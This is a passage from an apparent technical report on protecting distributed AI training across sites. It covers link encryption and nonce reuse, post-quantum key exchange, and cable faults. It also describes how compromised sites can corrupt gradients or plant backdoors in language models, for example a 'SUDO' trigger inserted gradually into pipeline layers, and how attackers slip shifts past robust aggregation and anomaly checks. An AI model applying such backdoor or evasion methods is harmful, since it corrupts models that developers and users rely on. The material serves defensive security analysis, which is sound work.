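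### Where the encryption happens

The encryption circuit can be in the optical equipment. A transponder packs the data into frames of fixed size and sends them without a pause. If it encrypts the whole payload of each frame, it also hides the traffic pattern. Only the transponder at the far end decrypts the data, and amplifiers along the route can strengthen the light without the key. The developer has to trust the transponders and whoever manages them. If the developer rents a wavelength and lets the carrier encrypt it, the carrier has the key, and the encryption doesn't protect the data from a state that the carrier is helping.

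MACsec, the IEEE standard for encrypting Ethernet, works between two neighboring ports on switches or routers. It hides everything in a packet except the Ethernet addresses of the two ports and a short header. Each switch has to decrypt a packet to see where to send it next, so MACsec does not give end-to-end encryption across several network segments, as AWS's *MAC Security in Direct Connect* warns. If a route passes through a router in a rented room halfway between the sites, the gradients are in plaintext inside that router. Gmail messages were similarly in plaintext behind Google's front-end servers in 2013.

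IPsec encrypts internet packets, and any number of routers can forward them without decrypting them. Usually a gateway at each site encrypts and decrypts the packets, so an eavesdropper between the sites sees the gateways' addresses but not those of the machines behind them. Speed is a difficulty. Microsoft's cloud gateway for such connections handles a total of 20 Gb/s, according to Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability*. The reference run would need 80 of these gateways in each direction, though specialized hardware is faster.

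Google designed its own protocol, PSP, to encrypt each connection separately in the servers' network cards. *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) explains that IPsec hardware stores the state of every connection in a table, which would take 5 gigabytes of memory on the card for 10 million connections. A PSP card can instead calculate the key for an incoming packet from a single master key and an index number in the packet. Software encryption had used about 0.7% of Google's processing power, and the cards saved 0.5%. But a dedicated training link could work with a few IPsec tunnels, so the size of the table matters less there.

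PSP's main advantage for training is that switches and routers never handle plaintext. Its main weakness is that an eavesdropper can see which machines are communicating. The sender may also leave part of the inner header readable so that engineers can diagnose problems.

| Method | What an eavesdropper still sees | Equipment that handles plaintext and must be trusted | Bytes added to a 1,500-byte packet |
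|---|---|---|---|
| Optical encryption | A constant stream | Transponders, and everything inside the sites | Usually none |
| MACsec | Port addresses, packet sizes and timing | Every switch and router on the route, and the servers | Up to 32 (2.1%) |
| IPsec between gateways | Gateway addresses, packet sizes and timing | Gateways, and everything behind them | About 55 (3.7%) |
| PSP | Server addresses, packet sizes and timing, some headers | Servers and their network cards | About 40 (2.7%) |

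The percentages shrink with larger packets. MACsec adds less than 0.4% to a 9,000-byte packet, a size many data centers use. An operator can use several of these methods at once.

### One packet through MACsec

Suppose a switch in Chicago sends 1,500 bytes of gradient values to a switch in Ashburn. Both have the same 256-bit session key, K. The sending switch numbers every packet it encrypts with that key. It joins the packet number to its own 64-bit identifier to form a nonce, a value that it must use only once with a given key. A sample packet in IEEE's *Media Access Control (MAC) Security* (2011) has the number 2,999,092,325. In hexadecimal notation its nonce is

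N = 12153524C0895E81 ‖ B2C28465

where the part before the bars is the identifier and the part after them is the packet number. (The IEEE's sample is authenticated without encryption, which MACsec also allows, but the nonce has the same form in both cases.)

The switch now needs a stream of random-looking bits to hide the data. AES is a function that turns any 16 bytes into another 16 bytes, which nobody can predict without the key. The switch applies it to the nonce followed by a block counter i, and combines each result with 16 bytes of the packet:

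Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ i)

P is the plaintext and C the ciphertext. The operation ⊕ (exclusive or) flips each bit of the data where the other value has a 1. Repeating it with the same value restores the original, so the receiver decrypts the same way the sender encrypts. This packet takes 94 blocks.

Encryption alone would not stop someone from altering the data, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. The switch therefore adds a 16-byte authentication tag:

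T = AES_K(N ‖ 1) ⊕ GHASH_H(A, C)

A is the part of the packet that stays readable, such as the addresses. GHASH treats A and C as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates its value at a secret point H, which the switch derives from the key. An attacker who changes anything in the packet can't work out the matching tag without H.

The packet number travels in the header, so the switch in Ashburn can rebuild the nonce. The switch first checks that the number is not below the lowest it will accept, which stops an attacker from recording a genuine packet and sending it again later. It then calculates the tag and drops the packet if the result differs from the tag it received. If the tags match, it decrypts the data and raises the lowest acceptable number. An operator whose packets sometimes arrive out of order can let the switch accept slightly older numbers, but then an attacker could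 replay very recent packets.

### Why a packet number must never repeat

If two packets share both a key and a nonce, the switch hides them with the same stream of bits. An eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts, and the stream cancels out:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

The eavesdropper then has the combination of two plaintexts without knowing the key. Wherever one packet contains zeros, as padding does, the result is the other packet's data. Combining the two tags also cancels the term AES_K(N ‖ 1) and leaves a polynomial equation in which H is the only unknown. An attacker who solves it can change later packets sent with the same key and give them valid tags.

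MACsec's original packet number has 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion packets. At 400 Gb/s and 1,500 bytes per packet it lasts

2³² × 1,500 × 8 / (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 129 seconds

At 800 Gb/s, a key's packet numbers last only 64 seconds. (Mick Seaman, an editor of the standard, wrote in 2011 that the smallest packets would use up the numbers in just over two seconds at 400 Gb/s. However, 64-byte packets would take at least five seconds.) A switch that follows the standard stops sending with that key when the numbers run out, so a late key change would probably interrupt the link and leave GPUs idle at both sites.

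To renew a session key, one switch generates a replacement and sends it to the other switch, encrypted with a longer-lived key they already share. A two-bit label in each packet tells the receiver which session key to use, so it can still decrypt packets sent with the old key while the new one takes over. But Seaman notes in *GCM Cipher Suites with Extended Packet Numbering* that a software upgrade can suspend this exchange for about 60 seconds, almost as long as the packet numbers last at 800 Gb/s.

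The IEEE solved the problem in *802.1AEbw-2013* (2013) by extending the packet number to 64 bits, which allows up to 2⁶⁴ packets per key, enough for about 17,500 years at 400 Gb/s. The header stays the same size because the switch sends only the lower 32 bits and the receiver works out the rest. According to Intel (2024), the receiver normally assumes that the upper half has not changed, but adds one to it if the lower half has just gone from near its maximum to near zero. To make room for the longer packet number in the 96-bit nonce, the identifier shrinks to 32 bits, and both switches mix in a further secret value that changes with each key. Operators must turn on the extension for every port of 40 Gb/s or more, according to Juniper's *MACSec*.

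Operators still have reasons to renew keys often. A thief who steals a session key can read only the traffic it encrypted. Long use of one key also makes ciphertext easier to distinguish from random data, because AES never turns two different blocks into the same result, while a random stream would occasionally repeat a block. After σ blocks, the chance that an eavesdropper could tell them apart is at most about σ²/2¹²⁹. A full 400 Gb/s port encrypts 2.7 × 10¹⁴ blocks a day, which puts that limit at about one in nine billion after a day and one in 70,000 after a year with the same key. An eavesdropper who could make this distinction would still be far from able to read the traffic, but daily or hourly renewal keeps the risk negligible with little overhead.

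### Delay and speed

Encryption hardly affects the delay on a long link. AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds of scrambling, and a hardware pipeline can work on many blocks at once. The receiver may have to hold a packet until it has checked the tag, but at 400 Gb/s a 1,500-byte packet arrives in 30 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel six meters in fiber. Even a slow encryptor that added 10 microseconds at each end would add only as much delay as 4 km of extra fiber, at 5 microseconds per kilometer. On NVIDIA's link between Chicago and Ashburn, where a signal took about 10,500 microseconds each way, those 20 microseconds would add 0.2%. Microsoft's *Double encryption* claims that MACsec causes no measurable increase in its links' delay, which is plausible given these figures.

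There is less independent evidence about throughput. Juniper lists routers that support MACsec on 400 Gb/s ports, Arista, another equipment maker, advertises line-rate MACsec from 10 to 400 Gb/s, and AWS offers it on connections of up to 400 Gb/s, but all three are describing their own products. In published research, a 2025 field test of quantum keys ran MACsec on a link of up to 100 Gb/s, but its purpose was to study the keys.

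The best public evidence of encryption at 800 Gb/s is Meta's description of its own network in *Building Prometheus* (2026). The paper describes switches with up to 432 ports of 800 Gb/s and says that MACsec protects the connections between them. The capacity between a pair of regions can reach 48 petabits per second, which would take 60,000 such ports. Meta gives no measurements with encryption turned on, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of an encrypted 800 Gb/s or 1.6 Tb/s port. The lack of tests is not very worrying, because AES-GCM encrypts blocks independently, so designers can reach higher speeds by adding circuits. A buyer can also test a port before a training run begins.

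### Recording now, decrypting later

A state that can't break the encryption today could record the traffic and wait for a quantum computer to decrypt it. A quantum computer would threaten the key exchange far more than AES itself. Two sites often agree on a key by an elliptic-curve exchange, in which each sends the other a public value. Ordinary computers would take impossibly long to work out the secret from those values, but a large quantum computer could do it quickly. The state would need recordings of both the key exchange and the traffic it protected.

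A quantum computer offers a much smaller advantage against AES. The best known method would find a 128-bit key in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps. That would take nearly 600 years at a billion steps per second, which is faster than anyone expects early machines to run. Splitting the search among many machines also helps less than it does with ordinary computers. Finding a 256-bit key is far out of reach.

The state needs to store only one copy of the weights, not the whole run. But models become outdated quickly, and weights stolen in 2026 may have little commercial value by the time anyone can decrypt them. Training data and research methods could stay sensitive for longer. The threat is therefore real but weaker for training links than for diplomatic messages or medical records.

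ML-KEM is the main replacement for elliptic-curve key exchange, which a large quantum computer could break. One site sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret that only the first can decrypt. No known method solves the underlying mathematical problem quickly, even on a quantum computer. The messages are larger than before, about 1.5 kilobytes each in the strongest version, but they add little traffic because the sites exchange them only when they set up a key. AES still encrypts the data itself. Many systems combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, so that an attacker has to break both. Switching to ML-KEM does not protect traffic that someone recorded before the change.

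Some MACsec links avoid the problem because staff load the same long-lived secret into both switches by hand, which leaves no public-key exchange for a quantum computer to break. But this secret protects all the session keys, so someone who recorded the link for a year and then copied the secret from a discarded switch could recover those keys and decrypt the year's traffic.

The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) gives the US timetable and requires AES with 256-bit keys and the strongest version of ML-KEM. Routers and similar equipment should support and prefer the new algorithms by 2026 and use nothing else by 2030. New purchases have to comply from January 2027. Operating systems and cloud services have until 2033 to switch completely. *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the suite as guidance for US national security systems, so it doesn't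 bind private AI developers. Executive Order 14412 covers more of the government. According to atsec's *CNSA compliance to be mandatory starting in 2027*, federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Network equipment makers sell to both the government and AI developers, so the developers will probably get compliant hardware even if they don't ask for it.

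### The dispute over quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) creates shared keys by sending single photons through the fiber. An eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs them, and the two sites can detect the disturbance. Supporters value QKD because its security depends on physics, whereas ML-KEM would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the math problem it relies on.

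*Long-term analysis of efficient-BB84 4-node network with optical switches in metropolitan environment* (2025) reports two months of operation in a four-node network. The system supplied MACsec with a new 256-bit key every minute. That is only about four bits per second, so a slow quantum link can supply keys for a very fast data link. But the MACsec connection had to start with a secret that the operators had installed beforehand, which it used until the first quantum keys were ready.

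One objection to QKD is that the two sites need some other way to confirm each other's identity, or an impostor in the middle could set up a separate key with each of them. Amplifiers are a bigger problem on long routes, because they destroy the quantum signal. Operators therefore build relay stations, typically every hundred kilometers or so, that receive each key and pass it on. Every relay has a copy of the key, and a 2,100 km route might need about 20 relays, in remote buildings where a developer would least want to keep keys. QKD also requires special hardware, and anyone who disturbs the photons can stop the supply of keys. The NSA does not recommend it for national security systems.

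Critics of quantum key distribution (QKD) have the better case for long training links, because ML-KEM runs on existing equipment and needs no trusted stations along the way. QKD may be useful as an additional source of keys between sites in the same metropolitan area, where a single span of fiber is enough.

### What the large companies document

Of the four largest operators, Meta makes the most direct statement about encrypting AI links. It says in one sentence that MACsec secures the connections between the switches that join its AI clusters across regions. It doesn't state the key length, how often the keys change, or whether the key exchange is safe from quantum computers.

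Microsoft says that it applies MACsec by default to all Azure traffic between data centers whenever that traffic leaves premises it controls, and its guide *Define network encryption requirements* repeats the policy. But the guide also says that traffic on one kind of private connection between a customer's own site and Azure is not currently encrypted, so a developer that used such a connection to train across its own data center and Microsoft's would have to add encryption itself. Microsoft's descriptions of its AI WAN, the dedicated network between its large training sites, do not mention encryption, and neither do *Azure Networking 2025* (Mahajan, 2025) and the company's other networking update. The general policy seems broad enough to cover the AI WAN, and an exception for such valuable traffic would be strange, but Microsoft has not explicitly said that the policy applies there.

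Google treats its wide-area network as "only semi-trusted", according to Dark Reading's *Google Sheds Light on Data Encryption Practices*. By 2017, it was automatically encrypting traffic between data centers with 128-bit keys. Google's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, says the company uses PSP within and between data centers and sets up keys by combining elliptic curves with ML-KEM. The default is still AES with 128-bit keys, which is secure by any current estimate but would not satisfy CNSA 2.0. The document excludes the very fast connections between chips inside Google's AI supercomputers. Traffic between distant sites presumably leaves those connections for the ordinary network, where PSP would encrypt it, but Google doesn't describe the path gradients take.

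Amazon documents the most layers of encryption. AWS's *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls* says that AWS applies 256-bit encryption at the physical layer to all traffic between its regions before it leaves AWS's secured buildings. AWS adds a separate layer of 256-bit encryption to traffic on the usual connections between customers' private networks in different regions. Amazon's hardware can also encrypt traffic between rented machines, including many with GPUs or Amazon's own AI chips, but only if they are in the same region, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*. A training run that spans regions therefore relies on the other two layers, and Amazon manages the keys for both.

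These accounts come from the companies themselves and describe policies more than particular links. The policies are specific enough, and have been public for long enough, that plaintext on a long-haul link at any of the four would now be surprising. But outsiders can't tell from these documents whether every port on an AI link has encryption turned on, or whether a port stops sending or falls back to plaintext when key agreement fails. The companies also say little about which employees can access the keys.

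## Could altered traffic or a compromised site corrupt the model?

Anyone who can change the gradients in a training run can degrade the finished model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker on the cable can change gradients only if the link lacks authentication, but an attacker who controls a site can do so even over a perfectly encrypted link, because the other sites accept that site's updates as genuine. Some ways of combining updates limit the harm, but they need honest participants to outnumber bad ones, which is impossible when one of only two sites is compromised.

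### On the cable or inside a site

A splitter only copies light, so an attacker who wants to alter the traffic has to cut the fiber and insert equipment that receives the signal, changes it and sends it on. On an unencrypted link, the usual error checks would not stop this. Transponders add error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the receiver work out which bits noise has flipped, and network equipment adds checksums to catch the errors that remain. Both use public formulas with no secret key, so the attacker can recompute them for the altered data.

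Suppose a sender adds up the numbers 12, 30 and 45 and attaches the last two digits of the sum, 87, as a checksum. If noise changes the 30 to 31, the receiver gets 88 and discards the message. An attacker who changes the 30 to 90 can also replace the checksum with 47, which is correct for the altered numbers, so the receiver accepts the message. Real checksums use other arithmetic, but an attacker can recompute them in the same way.

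MACsec's authentication tags prevent altered traffic from corrupting the model, because a 1,500-byte packet forged without the key has less than one chance in 10³⁶ of passing. An attacker on the path can still delay or destroy packets.

A valid authentication tag proves only that the sender had the key. Malware or a dishonest administrator can change a site's gradient before the network equipment encrypts it, and the packets will still carry valid tags. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) consider both an attacker who controls the computers and one who controls only the communication between them. Authenticated encryption protects against only the second. Researchers use the term "Byzantine" for a participant that may send anything.

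### How one update takes over an average

Suppose five sites each compute the gradient for one weight and average the results. The four honest sites get 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4. An attacker at the fifth site who wants the average to be −3 sends 5 × (−3) − 4 = −19. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the sites combine updates by any fixed weighted sum, one bad participant can force any outcome. The attacker needs to know the other updates to hit the target exactly, but can do damage without that knowledge by sending a very large number.

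AdamW limits the damage from an oversized gradient because it divides each update by the gradient's recent size. If a single gradient is a million times its usual size, the weight moves by about 32 learning rates in total under common settings (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999). The running average v is then so large that the weight barely changes, and it needs about 20,000 steps to recover, or 2.4 days of the reference run. Developers also commonly cap the overall size of the gradient. An attack this crude would show up in the training statistics, and Baruch and colleagues consider such attacks uninteresting because the operator would notice and respond.

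The sites must also keep an attacker from doing the averaging. In the common form of all-reduce, a compromised site can return a false total for the share of the weights it adds up. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies this problem in federated training of language models, in the case where the central server plants a backdoor. Each site can avoid the problem by collecting every site's update and combining them itself, but with many sites this takes much more traffic.

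### Rules that limit a bad update

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority of bad updates can't move very far. One such rule, the coordinate-wise median, takes the middle value for each weight separately, which gives 1.0 in the example. As long as fewer than half of the participants are bad, the median lies within the range of the honest values.

The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. If it drops one from each end, −19 and 1.1 disappear and the result is about 0.97. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the error of the trimmed mean is roughly proportional to

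α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where α is the share of bad participants, m is the number of participants and n is the amount of data each one uses. The first term doesn't shrink when more participants join with the same share of attackers. It shrinks only when each one uses more data.

Krum compares whole updates and picks one. If there are n participants and at most f are bad, each update Vᵢ gets the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

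where the sum covers its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, and Krum chooses the update with the lowest score. In the example, each update has two neighbors. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −19 scores about 796. Krum therefore returns 1.0.

Centered clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced, starts from a reference point v, usually the previous round's result. It shortens any update that is more than a distance τ from v and then averages:

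v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

With the center v = 1.0 and the clipping limit τ = 0.2, the bad update counts as −0.2 from the center instead of −20, and the result is 0.96.

All these rules treat an unusual update as suspicious because they assume that honest updates resemble one another. That assumption can fail even without an attacker. If only one of five batches contains a rare word, the gradients for its weight might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average is 1, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing about the word. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which half the examples belonged to one class and a quarter to another. Median-based rules never exceeded 75% accuracy because they ignored every other class. The researchers warn against using the median or Krum where gradients have many extreme values, as they often do in language tasks.

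This is probably less of a problem for frontier sites, because each averages over millions of tokens and rare words turn up in every batch. But the assumption would fail again if the sites had different data, for instance because a law required some of it to stay in one country.

### Attacks that stay within the noise

An attacker who knows the rule can choose values that pass it. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two bad ones of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves the wrong way although most participants are honest. The paper also describes an attack on Krum in which all the bad participants send the same small negative multiple of the honest average. Because their updates are identical, they have low distance scores, and Krum can choose one of them.

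Baruch and colleagues calculated how far attackers can shift the gradients they send without being detected. Suppose 24 of 50 participants are attackers. They need two more for a majority, so they look for a value that at least two honest participants will probably exceed by chance. If gradients are normally distributed, about 4% of honest values (2 in 50) lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The attackers all send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations for every weight, and that value becomes the median. They can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own data alone.

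In the main test, attackers controlled about a fifth of the 51 participants and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. The model was a small network that sorted images into ten classes, with 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack cut accuracy by 66% under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean and 52% under Bulyan, a rule that combines the two. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell by only 28%, because the honest majority diluted the shift.

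In a version with smaller shifts, 12 of the 51 participants planted a backdoor by teaching the model to give one fixed answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image. The model gave that answer for 81% of such images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but only 7% under averaging. Averaging isn't safe either, since the backdoor worked every time under it with stronger settings on an easier task.

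Small biases become dangerous when an attacker repeats them. Suppose random noise shifts a weight by about 1 unit per step in either direction, while an attacker adds 0.1 in a fixed direction. After 100 steps, the noise and the bias have each shifted the weight by about 10 units. After 10,000 steps, the noise has shifted it by about 100 units and the bias by 1,000. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule that evaluates each step separately can fully prevent this, because no single step contains enough evidence of the bias.

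Their remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its recent gradients, which they call worker momentum. Averaging cancels much of the noise in honest participants' gradients but none of the bias that bad participants add, so the bias is easier to detect. In tests with 25 participants, of whom 5 or 11 were bad, momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping performed best. However, the mathematical guarantee for centered clipping is weak. It applies only when at most 10% of participants are bad, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, which the researchers did not try to reduce.

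*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that uses the shared momentum to get around centered clipping, along with an improved defense. The 2019 attacks are still standard tests in 2026, for example in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026).

Most of this evidence comes from small image models trained with small batches, where gradients are noisy and tampering is easier to hide. Noise shrinks as batches grow, so gradients from large sites should be more similar, and a bias big enough to matter should be easier to detect. Nobody appears to have tested this at frontier scale.

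### Language models

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) tests robust aggregation on a language model with 38 million weights, trained by seven honest participants and two malicious ones. The participants' updates were combined using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With Muon, a recent optimizer, the strongest attack raised the model's perplexity only from 1.875 to 1.938. The result is encouraging, but the model was tiny and trained on simple stories, and the test covered only attacks meant to degrade the model overall.

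Backdoors are a more serious concern because they can leave the usual measures of quality unchanged. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 participants fine-tuned a language model. Each trained on its own data and then averaged its adapter, a small set of extra weights, with those of its neighbors. One participant trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word. Nothing seemed wrong for the first twelve rounds, but then refusals rose sharply. By the last round, the worst-affected honest participant refused 78% of the triggered requests, compared with 5% in a run without an attacker.

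In low-communication training such as DiLoCo, sites also train alone between exchanges, but there seems to be no published test of these attacks on a DiLoCo run between a few large sites. Each difference sums many local steps, which averages out some noise, as worker momentum does. But the outer optimizer prolongs the effect of a bad difference. Under its standard rule, a harmful contribution to the average difference moves the weights by about 1.3 times its size at once and 7 times over the following rounds. Excluding the bad site doesn't undo this unless the operator also cleans the momentum.

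In pipeline parallelism, the arrangement that best resists theft, a compromised site may hold the only copy of its layers, so there are no other copies to aggregate with it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues split a model with a billion weights among four participants, who fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second quarter of the layers. Before the run, the attacker trained those layers to make the model answer dangerous requests that ended in the word SUDO, and recorded how the weights changed. During the run, the attacker added a tenth of that change to the layers every 25 steps, ten times in all.

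The finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests that contained the trigger, compared with 20% for a model nobody had attacked. Its loss on the finance task barely changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time, whereas the same training erased a backdoor that the attacker had inserted all at once. The attacker had to know the starting model and how the participants had divided it, which is a weak obstacle for someone inside a company's own site.

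### Too few sites for a majority

When a run has only two sites and they disagree, comparing their values does not reveal which one is wrong. The median of two values is their average, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest has nothing left to average. More sites help, but how many a run needs depends on the rule for combining their values.

| Rule | Condition for f bad sites among n | Sites needed to tolerate one bad site |
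|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 5 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 7 |
| Centered clipping (proven guarantee) | n ≥ 10f | 10 |

Meeting the condition isn't enough to be safe. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum chose the update of a single attacker among ten participants in 26 of 40 steps. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyzes a slightly different version of Krum, whose squared error is at most

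6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the spread among the honest updates. With one bad site, this factor is 8 for five sites and 12 for three. With two sites the formula divides by zero, so there is no bound at all. Google DeepMind's run across four regions would have been too small for ordinary Krum.

A developer could try to create a majority by dividing each site into smaller groups of chips. If two sites have 50 groups each, the median of the 100 updates can tolerate up to 49 bad groups, which helps against a few hacked or faulty machines. But an attacker who takes over a whole site controls 50 groups, one more than the median can tolerate.

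With three such sites, the attacker would control 50 of 150 groups. That satisfies Krum's condition, but the attacker could still use Baruch and colleagues' method to move the median by about 0.94 standard deviations. Each site in the reference run would also have to send 50 gradients per step, raising the bandwidth needed from 1.6 to 80 Tb/s. The site could avoid this increase by combining its groups' updates locally and sending only the result, but an attacker who controlled the site could then change that result.

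### Recomputing a sample of the steps

A company that owns all its sites can check a site's work by repeating it, which is better than voting. In the reference run, each site already has the weights and the other's gradient. If the first site also gets the second site's batch and random seeds, it can recompute the second site's gradient and compare it with the one it received.

Checking every step this way would cancel the benefit of the second site, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. Checking a random sample is much cheaper. If the sites check a share p of the steps and the attacker corrupts k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

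1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Steps corrupted | Chance of detection, 1% checked | Chance of detection, 5% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

If the sites check each other at the same time, checking 1% of steps adds about 1% to the length of the run. The sites must choose which steps to check only after exchanging gradients, or the attacker could behave honestly on just those steps.

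Sampling works best against slow biases, because an attacker has to repeat them. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues note in *SENTINEL* (2026) that it fails against attacks that ruin a run within a few steps. It is also weak against the backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues, which needed only ten insertions. Recomputing every step between two checkpoints and comparing the final weights would be a better check for that backdoor, because it would reveal any insertion in between.

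Large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding may make a correct recomputation differ slightly from the original result. The sites therefore have to accept small differences, and a patient attacker could make changes small enough to be accepted. These changes would have to be much smaller than those robust aggregation can miss, because rounding differences are normally far smaller than the differences between batches. Recomputation can't detect poisoned data if both sites read the same poisoned copy, or malicious software if both run it. It is still the most promising check for two sites under one owner, since it can show which site was wrong.

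Redundancy can also be part of the training method. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) describes a scheme that gives overlapping tasks to several devices and then applies robust aggregation. Duplicating every task would take half of the computing power, which few developers would accept for a frontier run.

### Signatures, alarms and rollback

A site can attach a digital signature to each update, which proves who sent it and gives investigators a record that the sender can't plausibly deny. But an attacker who controls the site can probably use its signing key, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the update is correct. Signatures also stop being useful once sites add gradients together, since a signature on one gradient doesn't verify the sum.

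Anomaly checks look for unusual traffic without repeating the computation. Dolatabadi and colleagues built such a system for pipelines. Trusted computers between the stages keep a running average of the intermediate results and error signals, and exclude participants whose messages repeatedly stray too far from it. In a test with a model of 600 million weights and 128 participants, a quarter of them malicious, the system detected most attacks on the intermediate results within about 15 steps. One of these attacks, sending only zeros, would have raised the final loss from 3.8 to 11.8.

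The system missed attackers who reversed the sign of some or all of their error signals. These attacks raised the loss only to between 3.89 and 3.99, and Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an attack too small to detect can do only limited harm. That is reasonable for attacks meant to ruin training, the kind they tested. It is much less reassuring about backdoors, since the one Ersoy and colleagues planted left the loss nearly unchanged. The system also needs an initial period without attackers and an honest majority at each stage, so it would not suit a pipeline with one site per stage.

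Biswas and colleagues test for backdoors directly. Each participant shows each adapter it receives an example refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it, because backdoored adapters do so more often. All the adapter's recipients then vote. This reduced the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbors from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. However, the method tests only for refusals, and the vote again needs an honest majority.

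If a check finds an attack, the operator can return to an earlier checkpoint. Excluding the attacker and continuing from the current model is risky. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a network of 16 small image models persisted for many rounds after the attacker stopped. Even when the honest participants rejected 75% of the malicious updates, the backdoor worked 34% of the time on average.

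Rollback requires a checkpoint from before the attack, including clean optimizer averages. Keeping one 10 TB checkpoint a day for a month of the reference run takes 300 TB, a trivial amount for such a project. The lost training is a much greater loss. If the operator discovers the attack after ten days, rolling back discards 86,400 steps. An operator who doesn't know when the attack began also can't tell which checkpoint is clean.

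### Sabotage or a faulty chip?

A mismatch between two computations may come from a faulty chip rather than an attack. Some chips occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. It often comes from a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long use. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the training loss can stay similar to that of an error-free run while the weights drift away from their correct values. An operator who watches only the loss could therefore miss both a faulty chip and careful sabotage.

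Other faults are more visible. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights and found that faults caused sudden jumps in the loss and sometimes lasting changes to the weights. They limited the damage by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that faults do the most lasting harm in the forward pass when they affect the calculations that determine which tokens the model relates to one another. Recomputing only those calculations and adding two safeguards that need less computation slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

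These defenses against accidents also catch some sabotage, but an attacker can design a model update to look normal. To distinguish sabotage from a hardware fault, the operator can repeat the step on different chips at the same site and then at another site. A hardware fault should stay with one chip and disappear when the work moves elsewhere. If many healthy chips at one site produce errors that all push the model in the same direction, malicious software or a bad software update is more likely. A saboteur could still imitate a faulty chip by corrupting the results of only one machine, so errors that return after the chip is replaced could have either cause.

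## What happens to a training run when a cable is cut?

An attacker who can't read or alter the traffic between two sites can still stop it by cutting the fiber, and construction crews sometimes cut fiber by accident. If the sites train in lockstep and have no second route, the run stalls. The developer normally loses time and money but not the model, because each site still has a copy or a recent checkpoint to continue from.

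### How often cables break

Faults on undersea cables are fairly well documented. The International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions*, from the cable industry's association, gives 150 to 200 faults a year on about 1.7 million km of telecommunications cable. The number has stayed stable although the network has grown by 70% since 2014. ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond* gives over 170 repairs for 2025. Accidents with fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of the damage, and human accidents as a whole cause 70–80% of faults. Natural hazards and technical failures cause most of the rest.

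The committee estimates that under 1% of faults, or fewer than two a year, involve deliberate damage or intent that nobody could verify. It does not investigate causes itself, so the estimate depends on what owners and authorities find out. News coverage gives a different impression because most faults never become public. Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* cites a count of 237 publicized faults from 2015 to 2024, perhaps 12–16% of the total.

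Repairing a cable at sea requires a specialized ship, spare cable and often a permit. Crews repaired two Baltic cables within two weeks in November 2024, but repair times worldwide have grown considerably over the past 15 years, according to Digital Watch's *Panel 2*.

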